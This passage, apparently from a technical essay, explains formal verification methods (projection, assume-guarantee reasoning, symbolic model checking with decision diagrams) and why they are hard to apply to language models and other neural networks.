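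Boyd and colleagues show that an analyst can sometimes remove even modules that affect the answer. If all their influence passes through visible outputs, the analyst can treat those outputs as given. In the rover example, checking a daytime trip to a waypoint requires only the navigation module. At night, when the rover stands still and has to keep warm, the analyst can remove the navigation module but must keep the weather module and the joint module for battery and temperature. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for learned components. If a behavior involves only actions that no component outside a chosen group uses, an engineer can check it on that group alone, even if the learned components differ individually from the real ones.

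In a language model, each emitted token becomes part of the next input, creating a cycle in which any feature that affects the output can affect almost any later feature. Projection may work well for explaining the model's response to a fixed text, because the tokens are given, but it is less promising for questions about everything the model might write.

Assume–guarantee reasoning can deal with some cycles. Suppose the rover's battery works only if it is warm enough, and its heater works only if the voltage is high enough. An engineer could prove two statements:

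- If the temperature has been high enough so far, the voltage will be high enough at the next step.
- If the voltage has been high enough so far, the temperature will be high enough at the next step.

If both are high enough at the start, neither can be the first to fail, so both stay high enough forever. Each proof covers one part in detail and needs only a short assumption about the other.

The method depends on finding such an assumption, and the prime counters have no short one. The counters modulo 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 all reach their last values together once every 2,310 steps, and describing exactly when this happens takes a counter with 2,310 states. In a language model, a rule that reads a hundred features might need separate assumptions about many of them.

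Symbolic model checking keeps all the variables but describes sets of states with formulas. The formula "v0 = 1", for example, covers half the states of a binary counter of any size. Starting from the initial state, a program computes a formula for all states reachable in one step, adds those reachable in two, and continues until it finds no new states. It usually stores the formulas as decision diagrams, which test one variable after another and merge tests that lead to the same result.

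This works when the sets have compact diagrams, which can depend on the order of the variables. For example, a diagram for the formula that two 32-bit registers hold the same number needs 98 nodes if the order alternates between matching bits of the two registers. It needs almost 13 billion if all the bits of the first register come before those of the second, because it must then have a separate branch for every possible value of the first register. For some functions, no order gives a compact diagram. Even with compact diagrams, the search can take too many rounds. A simple version would need 30,029 for the six prime counters. Learned features are harder still because their activations are continuous and their rules are long weighted sums instead of short logical formulas.

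Results from these methods carry over to the network only if the extracted model matches it. A model that predicts each step correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 steps in a row right. When a search finds an input that leads to bad behavior in the extracted model, researchers can run the network on that input to see whether it behaves the same way. But a search that finds no such input doesn't show that the network is safe unless researchers can also check that the model and the network are equivalent, which nobody knows how to do.
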